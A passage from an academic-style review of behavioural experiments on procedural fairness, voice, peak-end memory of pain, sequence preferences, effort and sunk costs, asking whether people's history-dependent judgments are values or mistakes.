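Another part of the experiment suggests that this wasn't all they were doing. Van Prooijen and his co-authors varied whether Robin got a hearing, and they had sorted the students beforehand by whether they tended to favour equal shares or their own gain. When Robin got a hearing, both groups cared whether they got one too. When Robin didn't, only the students who favoured their own gain still cared. Speaking to the management would improve a candidate's chances whether or not Robin got a hearing, so the students who favoured equal shares must have had something else in mind, most likely equal treatment.

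### Voice after the decision

Lind, Kanfer and Earley tried to remove the hope of influence in a 1990 experiment, which MacCoun describes as perhaps the most direct test of the question. Students did a simulated work task, with their workload set by the experimenter, and were randomly assigned to one of three conditions.

| Condition | What the experimenter did |
|---|---|
| No voice | Set the workload without asking for an opinion |
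| Voice before the decision | Described a demanding schedule as tentative, asked for opinions, and then set a schedule closer to what the students wanted |
| Voice after the decision | Announced a schedule, said it was final, invited comments anyway, and then calmly repeated the decision |

Students who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings. Students who spoke after it gave lower ratings, but these were still significantly higher than the ratings from students who never spoke.

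Comparing late voice with no voice reveals more about the students' values than comparing early with late voice, because the students who spoke early also saw the experimenter give way. The experimenter had told the late speakers that nothing they said could change the decision, so speaking had no value as a means of influence. If they had cared only about influence, they should have rated the procedure no higher than the students who stayed silent. Lind and his co-authors concluded that voice makes a decision seem fairer "even when there is no chance of influencing the decision".

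That would make voice a good candidate for a path-dependent value. But the late speakers also felt more control than the silent students did, even though they had none. Perhaps some of them understandably didn't believe the experimenter, since managers often call a decision final and then change it. Those students would have rated the procedure highly because of a false belief.

Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) revived this explanation in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, finding that having voice in a process makes people think they will get what they want. Earlier correlational work by Earley and Lind suggests that the feeling of control doesn't account for the whole effect of voice, but correlations can't establish this. A cleaner test would include only students who were certain that nothing they said would change their workload.

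### Being heard as a sign of respect

Tom Tyler and Allan Lind offered a different explanation, which has dominated the field since the late 1980s. They argued that procedures show people where they stand in a group, and that an official who listens politely treats the speaker as someone who counts. If so, voice should matter more to people who belong to the group. *Group belongingness and procedural justice* (Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke, 2004) reports two experiments in which voice had a stronger effect on people whose peers had included them than on people whose peers had left them out.

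Respect could explain the voice effect as either a value or an inference. If the permit applicant wants the city to treat her with respect, the hearing gives her some of what she wants, whatever the official decides. But she may instead take the hearing as evidence that the official is honest, or that the city will treat her decently next year. That evidence can mislead her, because an official who has already decided to refuse the permit could still hold a courteous hearing.

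People seem to use procedures as evidence. Lind and Kees van den Bos argued that people judge an authority by its procedures when they lack better information. In their experiments, having a say mattered less to people who already knew whether the authority was trustworthy, knew what outcomes others had received, or learned their own outcome before the procedure. But it rarely stopped mattering altogether.

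Skitka and Houston similarly found that people's opinion of a verdict depended on whether the trial had been fair when the facts were unclear, but not when they had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent. In that case they thought a conviction was unfair however well the court had conducted the trial. A fair trial presumably reassured the first group that the verdict was right, while the second group already knew it was wrong. This is a sensible use of evidence, but it doesn't show that people value fair trials for their own sake.

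A bystander's concern for fair treatment is harder to explain by influence or standing. In a 1984 study that MacCoun cites, American first-graders disapproved of a mother who, without first asking a witness, punished her child for breaking a vase. The first-graders had nothing to gain and did not belong to the family. Cropanzano (2001) describes a third account, in which people care about fair treatment for moral reasons. The first-graders' disapproval fits this account, though they may have thought that the mother was more likely to punish the wrong child if she didn't ask.

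### Hearings that are only for show

A colleague of MacCoun watched a group of lawyers settle an injury case with a judge while their clients were out of the room. The plaintiff's lawyer warned that the plaintiff might refuse the settlement because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe as if for a trial and had her take the witness stand in an otherwise empty courtroom. She told her story and then accepted the settlement.

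MacCoun worries that authorities can use voice and courtesy as an easy way to get people to accept bad outcomes. Some scholars call this "false consciousness", a Marxist term for people's failure to see how a system works against them. The late speakers in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment add to the worry. If voice makes a decision seem fairer even when the experimenter says it can't change anything, it should work at least as well for an official who hides that it can't. Across 45 studies, fair procedure typically had the strongest effect on people who were unhappy with their outcomes, whom an authority would most want to placate.

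Whether the plaintiff made a mistake depends on what she wanted and believed. If she wanted to tell a judge what happened to her, she got what she wanted. If she thought the judge would use her testimony to decide how much she should receive, he deceived her, and she would probably be angry to find out. She could have signed the same settlement and given the same satisfaction rating in either case. The experiments show that voice affects people's verdicts, but a rating alone doesn't show that people would stand by the effect if they understood it.

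MacCoun suggests ways to investigate without first deciding which outcomes are just. Researchers can compare how much people think a procedure influences the result with how much it actually does. They can also explain that influence beforehand and see how people respond. The late-voice condition did roughly this, and the students still valued being heard, which counts against the view that the whole effect depends on deception.

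Asking people what they want from a procedure doesn't settle the question either, because their answers change. Tyler, Huo and Lind reported in 1999 that people who didn't yet know the outcome preferred procedures that seemed likely to get them the best result, but once they knew it, they judged procedures by how well the authorities had treated them.

The later view could be an attempt to feel better about a loss, but the earlier view may also be mistaken, since Americans overestimate how much self-interest drives their own opinions. MacCoun doesn't think either view is clearly right. An observer who treats an error as something a person would disown therefore has to decide when to ask her.

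### Lotteries and the options nobody chose

Calling a procedure unfair costs a student nothing, so economists have studied situations where objecting costs money. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2023) describes the ultimatum game as one of the field's standard experiments. In this game, a proposer offers to divide a sum of money with a responder. Both receive their shares if the responder accepts, and both get nothing if she refuses. Many responders around the world refuse very uneven offers, even when they play anonymously.

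In *Fair procedures. Evidence from games involving lotteries*, Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2006) studied a version in which a random draw chose the offer. People were more willing to accept an unequal split if the draw had been unbiased.

Suppose the draw gives a woman 2 out of 10. In one case, she was equally likely to get 8, and in the other, she was almost certain to get 2. In both cases, she can now take the 2 or leave both players with nothing. If only the remaining possibilities mattered to her, she would make the same choice each time. Like the mother who refused to toss her coin again, people in this experiment took account of chances that had already passed.

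This evidence avoids some of the problems with voice. The responder can't influence the draw, and the other player didn't choose the offer, so the responder has no bad intentions to punish. Bolton and his co-authors also studied a game in which two players gain by agreeing but each prefers a different agreement. They found that adding an unbiased lottery to the possible proposals had much the same effect on what people accepted and rejected as adding an even split.

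It is less clear that a responder would stand by her refusal. If she turns down 2 after a biased draw, she also takes 8 away from someone who did nothing wrong. She might defend this as a protest against the draw, or regret it after thinking about the other player. The experiment shows that she was willing to give up 2 to refuse, but she could still come to regret it.

In Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, fairness depended on options nobody chose. Two players, Red and Blue, bought units of a shared good for $0.10 each. In one game, both players benefited from the total number of units, and in another, they benefited only from the larger of the two purchases. Red moved first in both games. If both players cared only about money, Red would buy nothing and earn $1.14, and Blue would buy eight units and earn $0.35.

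The alternatives to this result were very different in the two games. When the total counted, Red could buy four units and leave Blue to buy the other four. Red would then earn $1.14 - 0.40 = 0.74$ dollars and Blue $0.35 + 0.40 = 0.75$ dollars. When only the larger purchase counted, Red's four units would be wasted unless Blue bought fewer than four. Blue would still have to buy eight to get the same benefit, and would still earn 0.35 dollars.

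The selfish result occurred in 61% of the last five rounds when the larger purchase counted, but in 17% when the total counted. In a third game, the total counted and both players chose at the same time. The predicted result was again very uneven, with Red paying for everything, and it occurred 1% of the time. The researchers concluded that people resist an unequal result if an alternative would have been more equal and better for the worse-off player.

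Once Red has bought nothing, Blue faces the same choices in the first two games, because Blue's purchase is both the total and the larger of the two. A Blue player who responds differently in the two games must be taking into account what Red could have done. But the 61% and 17% also reflect how often Red bought nothing, and Red had a better reason to contribute when contributions could be shared. The gap is therefore weaker evidence of a path-dependent judgment than Bolton's lotteries, where only the responder's remaining choice is compared.

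### The price of deciding for oneself

Some people would rather make a decision themselves even when someone else would make it just as well. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured the monetary value of this preference in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. Each participant playing a boss could choose how much effort to put into a project or hand the choice to an assistant. More effort cost more but made success more likely, so any level of effort amounted to a lottery with known chances.

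The boss stated the lowest effort from the assistant at which she would hand over control. At that level, she should be indifferent between the lottery she would get by keeping control, $L_k$, and the one she would get by handing it over, $L_h$. Later, the researchers asked her how much each lottery was worth to her with no decision attached. If she cared only about results, the two values should be equal.

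On average, $L_h$ was worth about 17% more than $L_k$. If keeping control gave her a lottery worth 100 points, the assistant would have to offer one worth about 117 before she gave up control. She was willing to forgo the difference to decide for herself.

This method excludes false beliefs better than most. A boss can't easily justify keeping control by saying that she would choose better, because her own later valuations show which lottery she prefers. Ferreira's *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* also found a significant value of control in France and Japan, and tested three possible motives for it: wanting power over others, independence from others, or the experience of relying on oneself. Only self-reliance made a significant difference in either country.

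Control is a familiar thing to value. A woman may build her own bookcase even though she knows a carpenter would do it better for the same money. But participants never saw their two sets of answers side by side with an explanation of what they had given up for control. Some might have said control was worth it, and others might have wanted to change their answers.

### Courts and police patrols

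People care about procedure outside the laboratory too, but researchers can rarely keep outcomes the same there. In the 1980s, New Jersey introduced arbitration hearings for car accident claims of up to $15,000 to save court time. According to MacCoun, who helped evaluate the programme, cases took longer instead, and the share of claimants who settled in private fell from 92% to 45%. In surveys, litigants rated the chance to tell their side of the story as more important than winning or keeping costs down.

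These people gave up a quicker settlement for a hearing, which is more convincing evidence than a rating. But some of them may have hoped that an arbitrator would award a better amount. In a later study of arbitration in American federal courts, litigants' decisions to accept an award were more strongly associated with how fair they thought the procedure was (standardised coefficient 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). But people who were already inclined to accept may have described the procedure more favourably.

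Random assignment deals with that problem. *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that randomly divided 120 high-crime places in three American cities into two groups. Officers assigned to one group took an intensive course on letting people speak, staying neutral, showing respect and making their motives clear. Officers assigned to the other group patrolled as usual.

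Observers found that the trained officers treated people more fairly in the street. Residents of the places they patrolled were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force. Recorded crime incidents fell by 14% relative to the other places, although calls to the police about crime did not fall significantly.

The trial shows that training can change how officers behave, which a questionnaire about imaginary managers could not show. It is weaker evidence about whether people value fair procedure in itself, because the trained officers also made far fewer arrests, so outcomes changed along with the officers' behavior. When the researchers asked directly about the fairness and legitimacy of the police, they found no significant difference between the two groups of places. One possible reason is that most residents had little contact with the officers.

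### Human and artificial judges

Experiments can also vary a procedure by changing who, or what, makes the decision. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked people to assess legal proceedings led by either a human judge or an AI system. They also varied whether the litigants had a hearing and how easy the decision was to interpret.

People thought the proceedings were fairer with a human judge than with an AI system. The gap was smaller when the AI system gave litigants a hearing, and also when its decisions were easier to interpret. Procedural features that people want from human officials therefore seem to matter with machines too, although an AI system presumably can't show respect in the way Tyler and Lind meant.

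Chen and his co-authors found that the remaining preference for human judges had more to do with beliefs about how accurate and thorough each judge would be than with concern for dignity. If that is right, much of the preference is a prediction, and people could revise it after learning how often each kind of judge gets cases wrong. A system that recorded "a human decided" as something people value in itself would keep giving it weight even after the prediction had turned out to be false. To find out how much of the preference is a value, researchers could tell participants that both judges are equally accurate and thorough, check that they believe it, and see how many still want the human.

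## Experiments on sequence and effort

A patient may judge a painful procedure by how it ended, and a man may like a bookcase more because he built it himself. Psychologists have found that two parts of event history, the order of good and bad moments and the effort behind a result, change people's judgments in ways that look like mistakes. But philosophers and economists have defended some very similar judgments as reasonable.

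### More pain with a better ending

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 students to hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds, then continued for another 30 while the water warmed by about one degree. For most students, the last 30 seconds hurt less but were still unpleasant. The experimenter then let each student choose which of the two to repeat in a third trial. Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial, even though the short one involved less pain overall.

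The students' choices depended on how much milder the ending felt. Seventeen of the 21 students whose reported discomfort fell by at least 2 points (on a scale from 0 to 14) chose the long trial. The other 11 students split almost evenly.

Kahneman and colleagues explain this by the peak-end rule. Under this rule, people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last moment, and ignore how long it lasted, which psychologists call duration neglect.

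In *Duration neglect by numbers*, Liersch and McKenzie (2009) discuss an example from a 1992 study by Varey and Kahneman, in which people read lists of discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes.

| Ratings | Total | Peak | End | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The longer episode contains everything in the shorter one plus five more minutes of discomfort, but the people in the study judged it less bad, as the peak-end rule predicts. Their judgment violates temporal monotonicity, the rule that adding painful moments to an episode makes it worse. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) wrote that this rule has "the force of a logical principle".

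*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), the latest meta-analysis, covers 174 effect sizes. It found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and people's later evaluations, and essentially no effect of duration. However, the average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end did. Episodes with a bad peak and a bad end usually have a bad average too, so these correlations are better evidence that people neglect duration than that they rely on the peak and end in particular.

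The rule also has limits. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) describes research in which peaks and ends stopped predicting evaluations well between three and seven weeks after the event. It also describes a study of ordinary days in which people largely ignored how the day ended.

### A trial with colonoscopy patients

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested the idea on 682 outpatients. For a random half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was less painful than the rest of the procedure. The patients did not know which version they were getting.

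| | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Total discomfort, rated afterwards (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Rank among eight unpleasant experiences (8 is worst) | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The differences in pain and memory were statistically significant, but the difference in return rates became significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for patients' medical history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctor found. The adjusted odds of returning were 41% higher in the extended group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 96%. The trial is therefore good evidence about memory but weaker evidence about later choices.

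The extended procedures are also a milder case than the cold-water trials. They took only about a minute longer on average, and average pain was 3.5 with the extension and 3.7 without it, so average pain multiplied by average length was almost the same for both groups. The extra minutes presumably added some discomfort for each patient who had them, but proportionally far less than adding 30 seconds to a one-minute trial.

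### Did the students make a mistake?

Kahneman and colleagues thought that the students had made a mistake in choosing the long trial. None of the students mentioned an advantage of the long trial that could justify the extra pain. On average, they rated it as causing less overall discomfort than the short one, which was false. One student came close to disowning the choice after comparing how long the two trials had lasted, muttering, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

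Forgetting the durations doesn't explain the choices well. Seventeen of the 32 students correctly said that the long trial had lasted longer, nine noticed no difference and six thought it was shorter. Their answers had little to do with which trial they chose. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that most students could have used what they knew about duration but didn't think to.

Neglecting duration is not always wrong, however. In *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein, 2000), three researchers who had disagreed on the subject agreed that when someone asks how painful a colonoscopy was, they usually want to hear about the worst moment, so the patient can properly leave out how long the procedure took.

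Ariely and Loewenstein added that a memory without duration can be more useful than one that includes it. Suppose a woman remembers a two-hour drive as dull and is considering a four-hour one. She can combine "dull" with "four hours". If she remembered only a total amount of boredom, she would first have to work out how much of it came from the length of the old drive.

Ariely and Loewenstein argue that duration neglect leads to bad choices only if people don't know how long the next episode will last, can't control its length, and would have been right to expect about the same length as before. The cold-water experiment seems to meet all three conditions. Ariely and Loewenstein think such situations are very rare in ordinary life, while Kahneman thinks people often choose by their stored liking for an episode, without considering how long it lasted.

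A student could also value the long trial because it leaves a better memory, which monotonicity doesn't account for. The pain is over in a minute and a half, but the memory might last for years, so improving it could be worth 30 seconds of milder pain. Kahneman and colleagues considered this explanation and rejected it. They thought the students trusted their memories and hadn't weighed the extra pain against anything.

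One could test this by interrupting a student after 60 seconds, explaining how the ending affects memory, and offering either a dry towel or another 30 seconds in slightly warmer water. If many students kept their hands in, that would favour the value reading. Kahneman and colleagues expected the students to take the towel but did not make the offer.

The colonoscopy trial also did not include a group of patients who knew about the extension and its purpose. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, points out that nobody knows whether patients would still benefit if doctors explained the extension to them. He argues that doctors who extend a procedure without this explanation fail to respect their patients' autonomy. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, had already asked whether doctors should prolong pain to make patients judge the whole episode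 less bad.

Informing patients might not settle whether their preference is a value or an error. Kahneman and colleagues expected few patients to agree to extra pain just to improve a memory, but they expected most patients who had been through both versions to choose to repeat the longer one. Both groups are informed, one by a description and the other by experience, so anyone who defines an error as something a well-informed person would disown has to decide which kind of information counts.

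### Saving the best for last

People also care about endings when they plan ahead. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 Harvard students about free dinners at a fancy French restaurant and a local Greek one. Of the 86% who preferred French food, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when they chose the order of the two dinners, 57% put the French one second.

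These majorities conflict with the usual assumption that the value of a sequence is a weighted sum of the values of its parts. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights on dinners in one month and in two, and let $F$ and $G$ be the values of the French and Greek dinners, with $F > G > 0$. Someone who wants the French dinner sooner must have $w_1 > w_2$. If she also prefers Greek then French, then

$$w_1 G + w_2 F > w_1 F + w_2 G,$$

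which rearranges to $(w_2 - w_1)(F - G) > 0$, so $w_2 > w_1$. No weights can satisfy both conditions.

The same thing happened when Loewenstein and Prelec replaced the Greek dinner with dinner at home. Most people eat at home on most nights anyway, so this barely changed the options and mainly reminded the students that they were choosing between sequences.

In another question, visitors to a Chicago museum chose the order of two weekends, one with an irritating aunt and one with friends. When the weekends were consecutive, 90% chose to see the aunt first, but only 52% did when they were six months apart. Presumably weekends that far apart feel less like parts of one sequence.

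This preference looks more like a value than the cold-water choice does, because the students weren't relying on a faulty memory of how the dinners had felt. But some of their reasons may have been ordinary predictions about what they would enjoy. A student who saves the French dinner for last can look forward to it for longer, and it may taste better after a plainer meal. In that case, she could choose the improving sequence because it gives her more pleasure, without valuing improvement for its own sake.

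Loewenstein and Prelec also suggest that people may see any decline as a loss, regardless of how the sequence would feel as it unfolds. That would be closer to an error if they want enjoyment from the dinners.

Researchers could separate these explanations by telling people that both sequences would bring the same total enjoyment, including the pleasure of looking forward, and checking that they believed it. If people still preferred the improving sequence, that would be good evidence of a value, but the dinner questions didn't include this test.

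In a 1991 survey by Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman, most respondents preferred a rising salary to a falling one with the same total, although someone with the falling salary could save the early money, earn interest and end up with more to spend. The researchers presented this argument along with arguments for the rising salary, and most people still preferred the rising salary. They may have valued the rise itself, or they may have doubted that they would save.

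### When people can see the whole sequence

We can't tell errors from values just by checking whether people judged a sequence from memory or had all of it in front of them. The people who preferred 2, 5, 8, 4 to 2, 5, 8 had every rating on the page, and they still neglected duration.

Liersch and McKenzie suspected that the lists were partly responsible for duration neglect, because averaging a column of numbers feels more natural than adding it up. They asked 113 students to judge 36 episodes and showed some of them bar charts instead of lists, so that the shaded area roughly represented the total discomfort. Duration neglect disappeared in the students who saw the charts.

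When the total was easy to see, people used it, which suggests that they had cared about it all along. With the dinners, drawing attention to the whole sequence had the opposite effect. Only 20% of the students who preferred French food wanted to postpone the French dinner when it was the only one mentioned, but 57% did when they saw both dinners.

Seeing the sequence more clearly weakened the preference for a longer bad episode and strengthened the preference for an improving series of good ones. This is some of the better evidence that the two preferences differ in kind, but it is indirect. The studies used different people, and judging a stranger's discomfort is very different from planning one's own dinners. A bar chart may also lead people to add, just as a list leads them to average.

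### The shape of a life

The philosopher David Velleman made the best-known case for caring about sequence in his 1991 paper *Well-Being and Time*. He imagines one life that begins with deprivation and setbacks and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. Another life begins very well and gets steadily worse. Even if the good and bad moments in the two lives add up to the same total, most people would think the improving life was better.

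Velleman argues that later events can change the meaning of earlier ones. He does not think that an upward slope is good in itself. Suppose a man has ten miserable years of marriage. In one version of his life, he leaves, remarries happily, and regards those ten years as wasted. In another, he and his wife learn from their troubles and become happy together. The years might feel equally good or bad in both lives, but in the second the bad years helped to produce the good ones.

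This argument gives little support to the students' choice in the cold-water experiment, because the last 30 seconds didn't redeem the first 60 or teach the students anything. The argument does show that temporal monotonicity isn't always a safe principle, because an extra year can affect the value of a life by changing what the earlier years amounted to.

People's intuitions about whole lives may partly come from the same habits as their judgments of pain. Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi reported in 2001 that people rated a wonderful life that ended suddenly as better than the same life with five more years that were pleasant but less so. They called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. People also rated a terrible life as better if it had five extra years that were bad but less so.

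Both results are what one would expect if people were averaging. Presumably few of the raters would refuse five pleasant years for themselves, or choose five more bad years to raise their average.

Velleman's account predicts that people will prefer an improving life much more strongly when the early struggles lead to the later success than when the success comes from a lottery ticket. If the preference is equally strong however the improvement comes about, averaging or a bias towards endings is a better explanation. The James Dean study varied how lives ended but not whether the early years helped bring about the ending.

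### Effort as a clue to quality

Judgments about effort raise a similar problem. In *The effort heuristic* (2004), Justin Kruger and colleagues had people read a poem and told some of them that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others that he had spent 18. Those told 18 hours thought the poem was better and worth more money. In a second experiment, people compared two abstract paintings and tended to prefer whichever one had supposedly taken 26 hours rather than 4. Self-described experts showed the effect too.

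Ignazio Ziano and colleagues repeated the poem and painting experiments and reported mixed results in 2023, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Effort is often a reasonable clue to quality, since a poet who spends longer on a poem has more time to fix bad lines. It becomes misleading if a reader relies on it when she could learn more from the poem itself. This differs from valuing the poem partly because she admires the work that went into it.

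Kruger's third experiment offers a way to tell whether people value effort itself or use it as a clue to quality. People judged medieval armour from either clear or blurry pictures, and the hours it had supposedly taken to make influenced them more when the pictures were blurry. People who use effort as a clue should rely on it less when they can see the object well, while those who value effort itself have no such reason to care less about it. The result suggests that people were mostly using effort to guess at quality.

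An experiment that favoured the value reading would need to hold quality fixed and show that people still cared how the object was made. In 2012, George Newman and Paul Bloom came close to this with two nearly identical paintings. People valued the second painting less if the painter had deliberately copied the first than if the resemblance was a coincidence. The painting was much the same either way, so the difference came from its history. But this shows that people care about originality, not necessarily that they care about effort, since a copyist may work just as hard as the artist he copies.

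### Things people make themselves

The effort can also be one's own. Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely (2012) named the IKEA effect after the Swedish company that sells furniture for customers to assemble. In one of their experiments, some people assembled a plain storage box and others inspected one already assembled. Both groups then bid their own money for the box. The builders bid 78 cents on average, and the others bid 48 cents.

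In another experiment, people folded paper cranes or frogs. They would pay about 23 cents for their own creations, while other people would pay only about 5 cents for them, but 27 cents for origami made by experts. In 2017, Marko Sarstedt and colleagues found the IKEA effect in a conceptual replication.

Participants who bid extra for their own crumpled origami frogs may not have been making a mistake. They might have wanted a souvenir of an enjoyable afternoon, or been proud of making something by hand. But they also wrongly expected other people to value their work highly, and this belief may have raised their bids.

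Norton and colleagues found that the IKEA effect faded when people built something and then took it apart, or when they failed to finish, so effort alone doesn't produce it. This finding fits fairly well with the effect being a value, since people are proud of what they complete, but it also fits with a mistake, because a finished object gives its maker something to overrate.

A better test would show each person who folded a frog what strangers had offered for it, then let them bid again. If they still offered 23 cents, the bid would seem to reflect sentimental value. If they dropped to 5 cents, they had probably misjudged the frog. The 2012 experiments measured the folders' beliefs about other people's opinions, but did not correct those beliefs and ask for new bids.

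### Earned and unearned money

People also consider effort when they judge what others deserve. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Alexander Cappelen and colleagues (2007) had students choose how much to invest, randomly assigned them high or low rates of return, and then asked them to divide a pair's combined earnings.

The following example has the same structure. In both histories, Anna produces 800 and Ben produces 400.

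| | Both invest 200; Anna's return is 4 and Ben's is 2 | Anna invests 200 and Ben invests 100; both returns are 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 600 each | 600 each |
| Libertarian: each keeps what he or she produced | 800 and 400 | 800 and 400 |
| Liberal egalitarian: shares follow investments | 600 each | 800 and 400 |

Only the liberal egalitarian treats the two histories differently, because Anna's extra 400 comes from luck in one and from her choice in the other. Cappelen and colleagues estimated that about 38% of the students were liberal egalitarians, about 44% were strict egalitarians and about 18% were libertarians. These estimates account for the students also wanting money for themselves.

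Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020) removed self-interest by asking thousands of Americans and Norwegians to act as spectators. Two workers had done the same job, and one was due to receive all the money. A spectator could redistribute the money or leave it alone. Both groups accepted much more inequality when the money was due to go to the better worker than when a lottery had picked the winner, although Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians overall.

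The case for a path-dependent value is stronger here than for the poem or the origami. A spectator who gives more to the better worker already knows how much money there is and why one worker is due to receive it, so she isn't using effort to guess how good something is. Her choice depends on history even though she knows the relevant facts and has nothing to gain, which is close to the evidence one would want.

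However, people can misapply a value they really hold. Peter Andre found in *Shallow Meritocracy* that American spectators rewarded hard work but made no allowance for circumstances that had discouraged some workers from working hard. For example, a worker who expects a low wage has less reason to work hard. Some spectators thought it fair to reward effort regardless of circumstances. Others made no allowance because they couldn't know how hard the worker would have tried under equal conditions.

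Andre's findings suggest that spectators who gave the same reward could have had different reasons. A system that learned only from their payments would record the same concern for effort whatever the reason. To distinguish the reasons, it would need data on what spectators paid when they knew how the disadvantaged worker would have behaved with equal incentives.

### Honouring sunk costs

Effort and money already spent can also affect whether people continue a project. A sunk cost is one that cannot be recovered, and economists usually teach that it should not affect later decisions.

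Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked people to imagine running an airline that could spend its last research money on a plane that radar couldn't detect. A rival had just started selling a better one. When the project was 90% complete, 41 of 48 people chose to finish it. When the airline hadn't started the project, only 10 of 60 chose to spend the money on it.

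These two situations differ slightly, because a nearly complete project may be more likely to produce a plane. Arkes and Blumer avoided this problem in a field experiment by randomly charging 60 buyers of theatre season tickets either the full price or one of two discounted prices. Over the first half of the season, those who had paid full price went to 4.1 plays on average, while those with discounts went to about 3.3. Attendance did not clearly differ in the second half.

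Later evidence is mixed. In 2014, a large replication project called Many Labs asked over 6,000 people to imagine having a ticket to a football game on a freezing day. People were slightly more inclined to go if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free. In a Dutch field experiment, Nadine Ketel and colleagues (2016) gave students random discounts on extra tutorials and found no overall relation between the size of the discount and attendance.

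Some of the sunk-cost effect comes from false beliefs. Arkes and Blumer found that people who had already invested in a project thought it more likely to succeed than people who had not. An investor who continues because she overestimates the chance of success is making an ordinary forecasting error, whether or not she also thinks past investments should be honoured.

Thomas Kelly defended some cases of honouring sunk costs in his 2004 paper *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past*. People can't undo a past sacrifice, but what they do now can affect whether it was in vain. A woman whose father spent his last years building a boat might finish it, even though she could buy a better one for less, because she wants his work to have led to something. If she knows all this and still wants to finish it, the standard advice to ignore sunk costs gives her no reason to stop,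 because it assumes that she doesn't care about redeeming his effort.

Kelly's defence doesn't cover every sunk cost. Someone who sits through a dreadful play because the ticket was expensive loses the evening as well as the money, and he doesn't obviously redeem the money by being bored.

In *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy* (2020), Ryan Doody offers a defence of honouring sunk costs that could apply to the theatre case. People depend on others to cooperate with them, so they reasonably want a good story to tell about their behaviour over time. Someone who abandons a costly project reveals that the earlier investment was a waste, and others may conclude that she plans badly. She can sometimes avoid that impression by carrying on.

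The two defences predict different behaviour. If Kelly's reason explains why people continue, they should be keenest to do so when it would give a past sacrifice some point, even if nobody is watching. If Doody's reason explains it, they should be less inclined to continue when nobody could learn what they had spent. The theatre-goers are a slightly awkward case for Doody, since other people in the audience presumably didn't know who had paid full price, but people may also want a good story to tell themselves.

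Christopher Olivola reported in 2018 that people also continue with things because of costs that someone else has borne. They may want to make the other person's sacrifice worthwhile, or they may be following a general habit of avoiding waste without considering whether continuing does any good.

The strongest evidence that honoring sunk costs reflects a value would be people who had accurate beliefs about the project's prospects, understood the argument for ignoring the past, and still chose to continue. Arkes and Blumer found that students who had taken economics courses were just as prone to the effect as other students. This is a weak test, because the students may not have remembered the argument or noticed that it applied. People became more willing to ignore sunk costs after Richard Larrick, James Morgan and Richard Nisbett taught them the argument directly in a 1990 study. Many of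 them had apparently been making a mistake by their own standards, although the study didn't test projects with personal meaning, such as a father's boat.

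## Experiments and records on the order in which information arrives

An employer marks only part of a job applicant's test. The applicant may learn this before or after she hears whether she got the job, but the employer did the same things either way. If she thinks the employer was fairer in one case than in the other, the difference comes from the order in which she learned the two facts.

*Procedural and Distributive Justice* (Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke, 1997) reports two experiments that varied whether a procedure was accurate, whether the outcome was favourable, and whether participants learned about the procedure before or after the outcome. In this line of research, an accurate procedure uses all the relevant information and an inaccurate one uses only some of it. Whatever participants learned first had more influence on what they judged to be fair.

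Van den Bos and colleagues had predicted this from fairness heuristic theory, the idea that people quickly form an impression of how fair something is and then use it to interpret later facts.

People tend to accept a result more readily when they think the procedure was fair, and this may reflect something they value. But if the strength of this tendency also depends on when they hear about the procedure, a single judgment can contain both a value and an order effect.

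A simplified example with invented numbers shows how. Score the procedure +1 if it was accurate and −1 if it wasn't, and the outcome +1 if the applicant got the job and −1 if she didn't. Suppose her verdict is

$$v = 2 \times (\text{the fact she learns first}) + 1 \times (\text{the fact she learns second}),$$

and she calls the employer fair if $v$ is positive.

| | She learns about the marking first | She learns about the job first |
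|---|---|---|
| Accurate marking, job offered | 3 | 3 |
| Accurate marking, job refused | 1 | −1 |
| Inaccurate marking, job offered | −1 | 1 |
| Inaccurate marking, job refused | −3 | −3 |

Accurate marking raises her verdict in both columns, so she cares about it whatever the order. But in the two middle rows, her verdict on the same facts switches between fair and unfair depending on the order. An observer who saw only the left column would conclude that she cares twice as much about the marking as about the job, and one who saw only the right column would conclude the reverse. Averaging the columns removes the effect of order and gives the two equal weight, but that doesn't show she would endorse equal weights if she thought about it.

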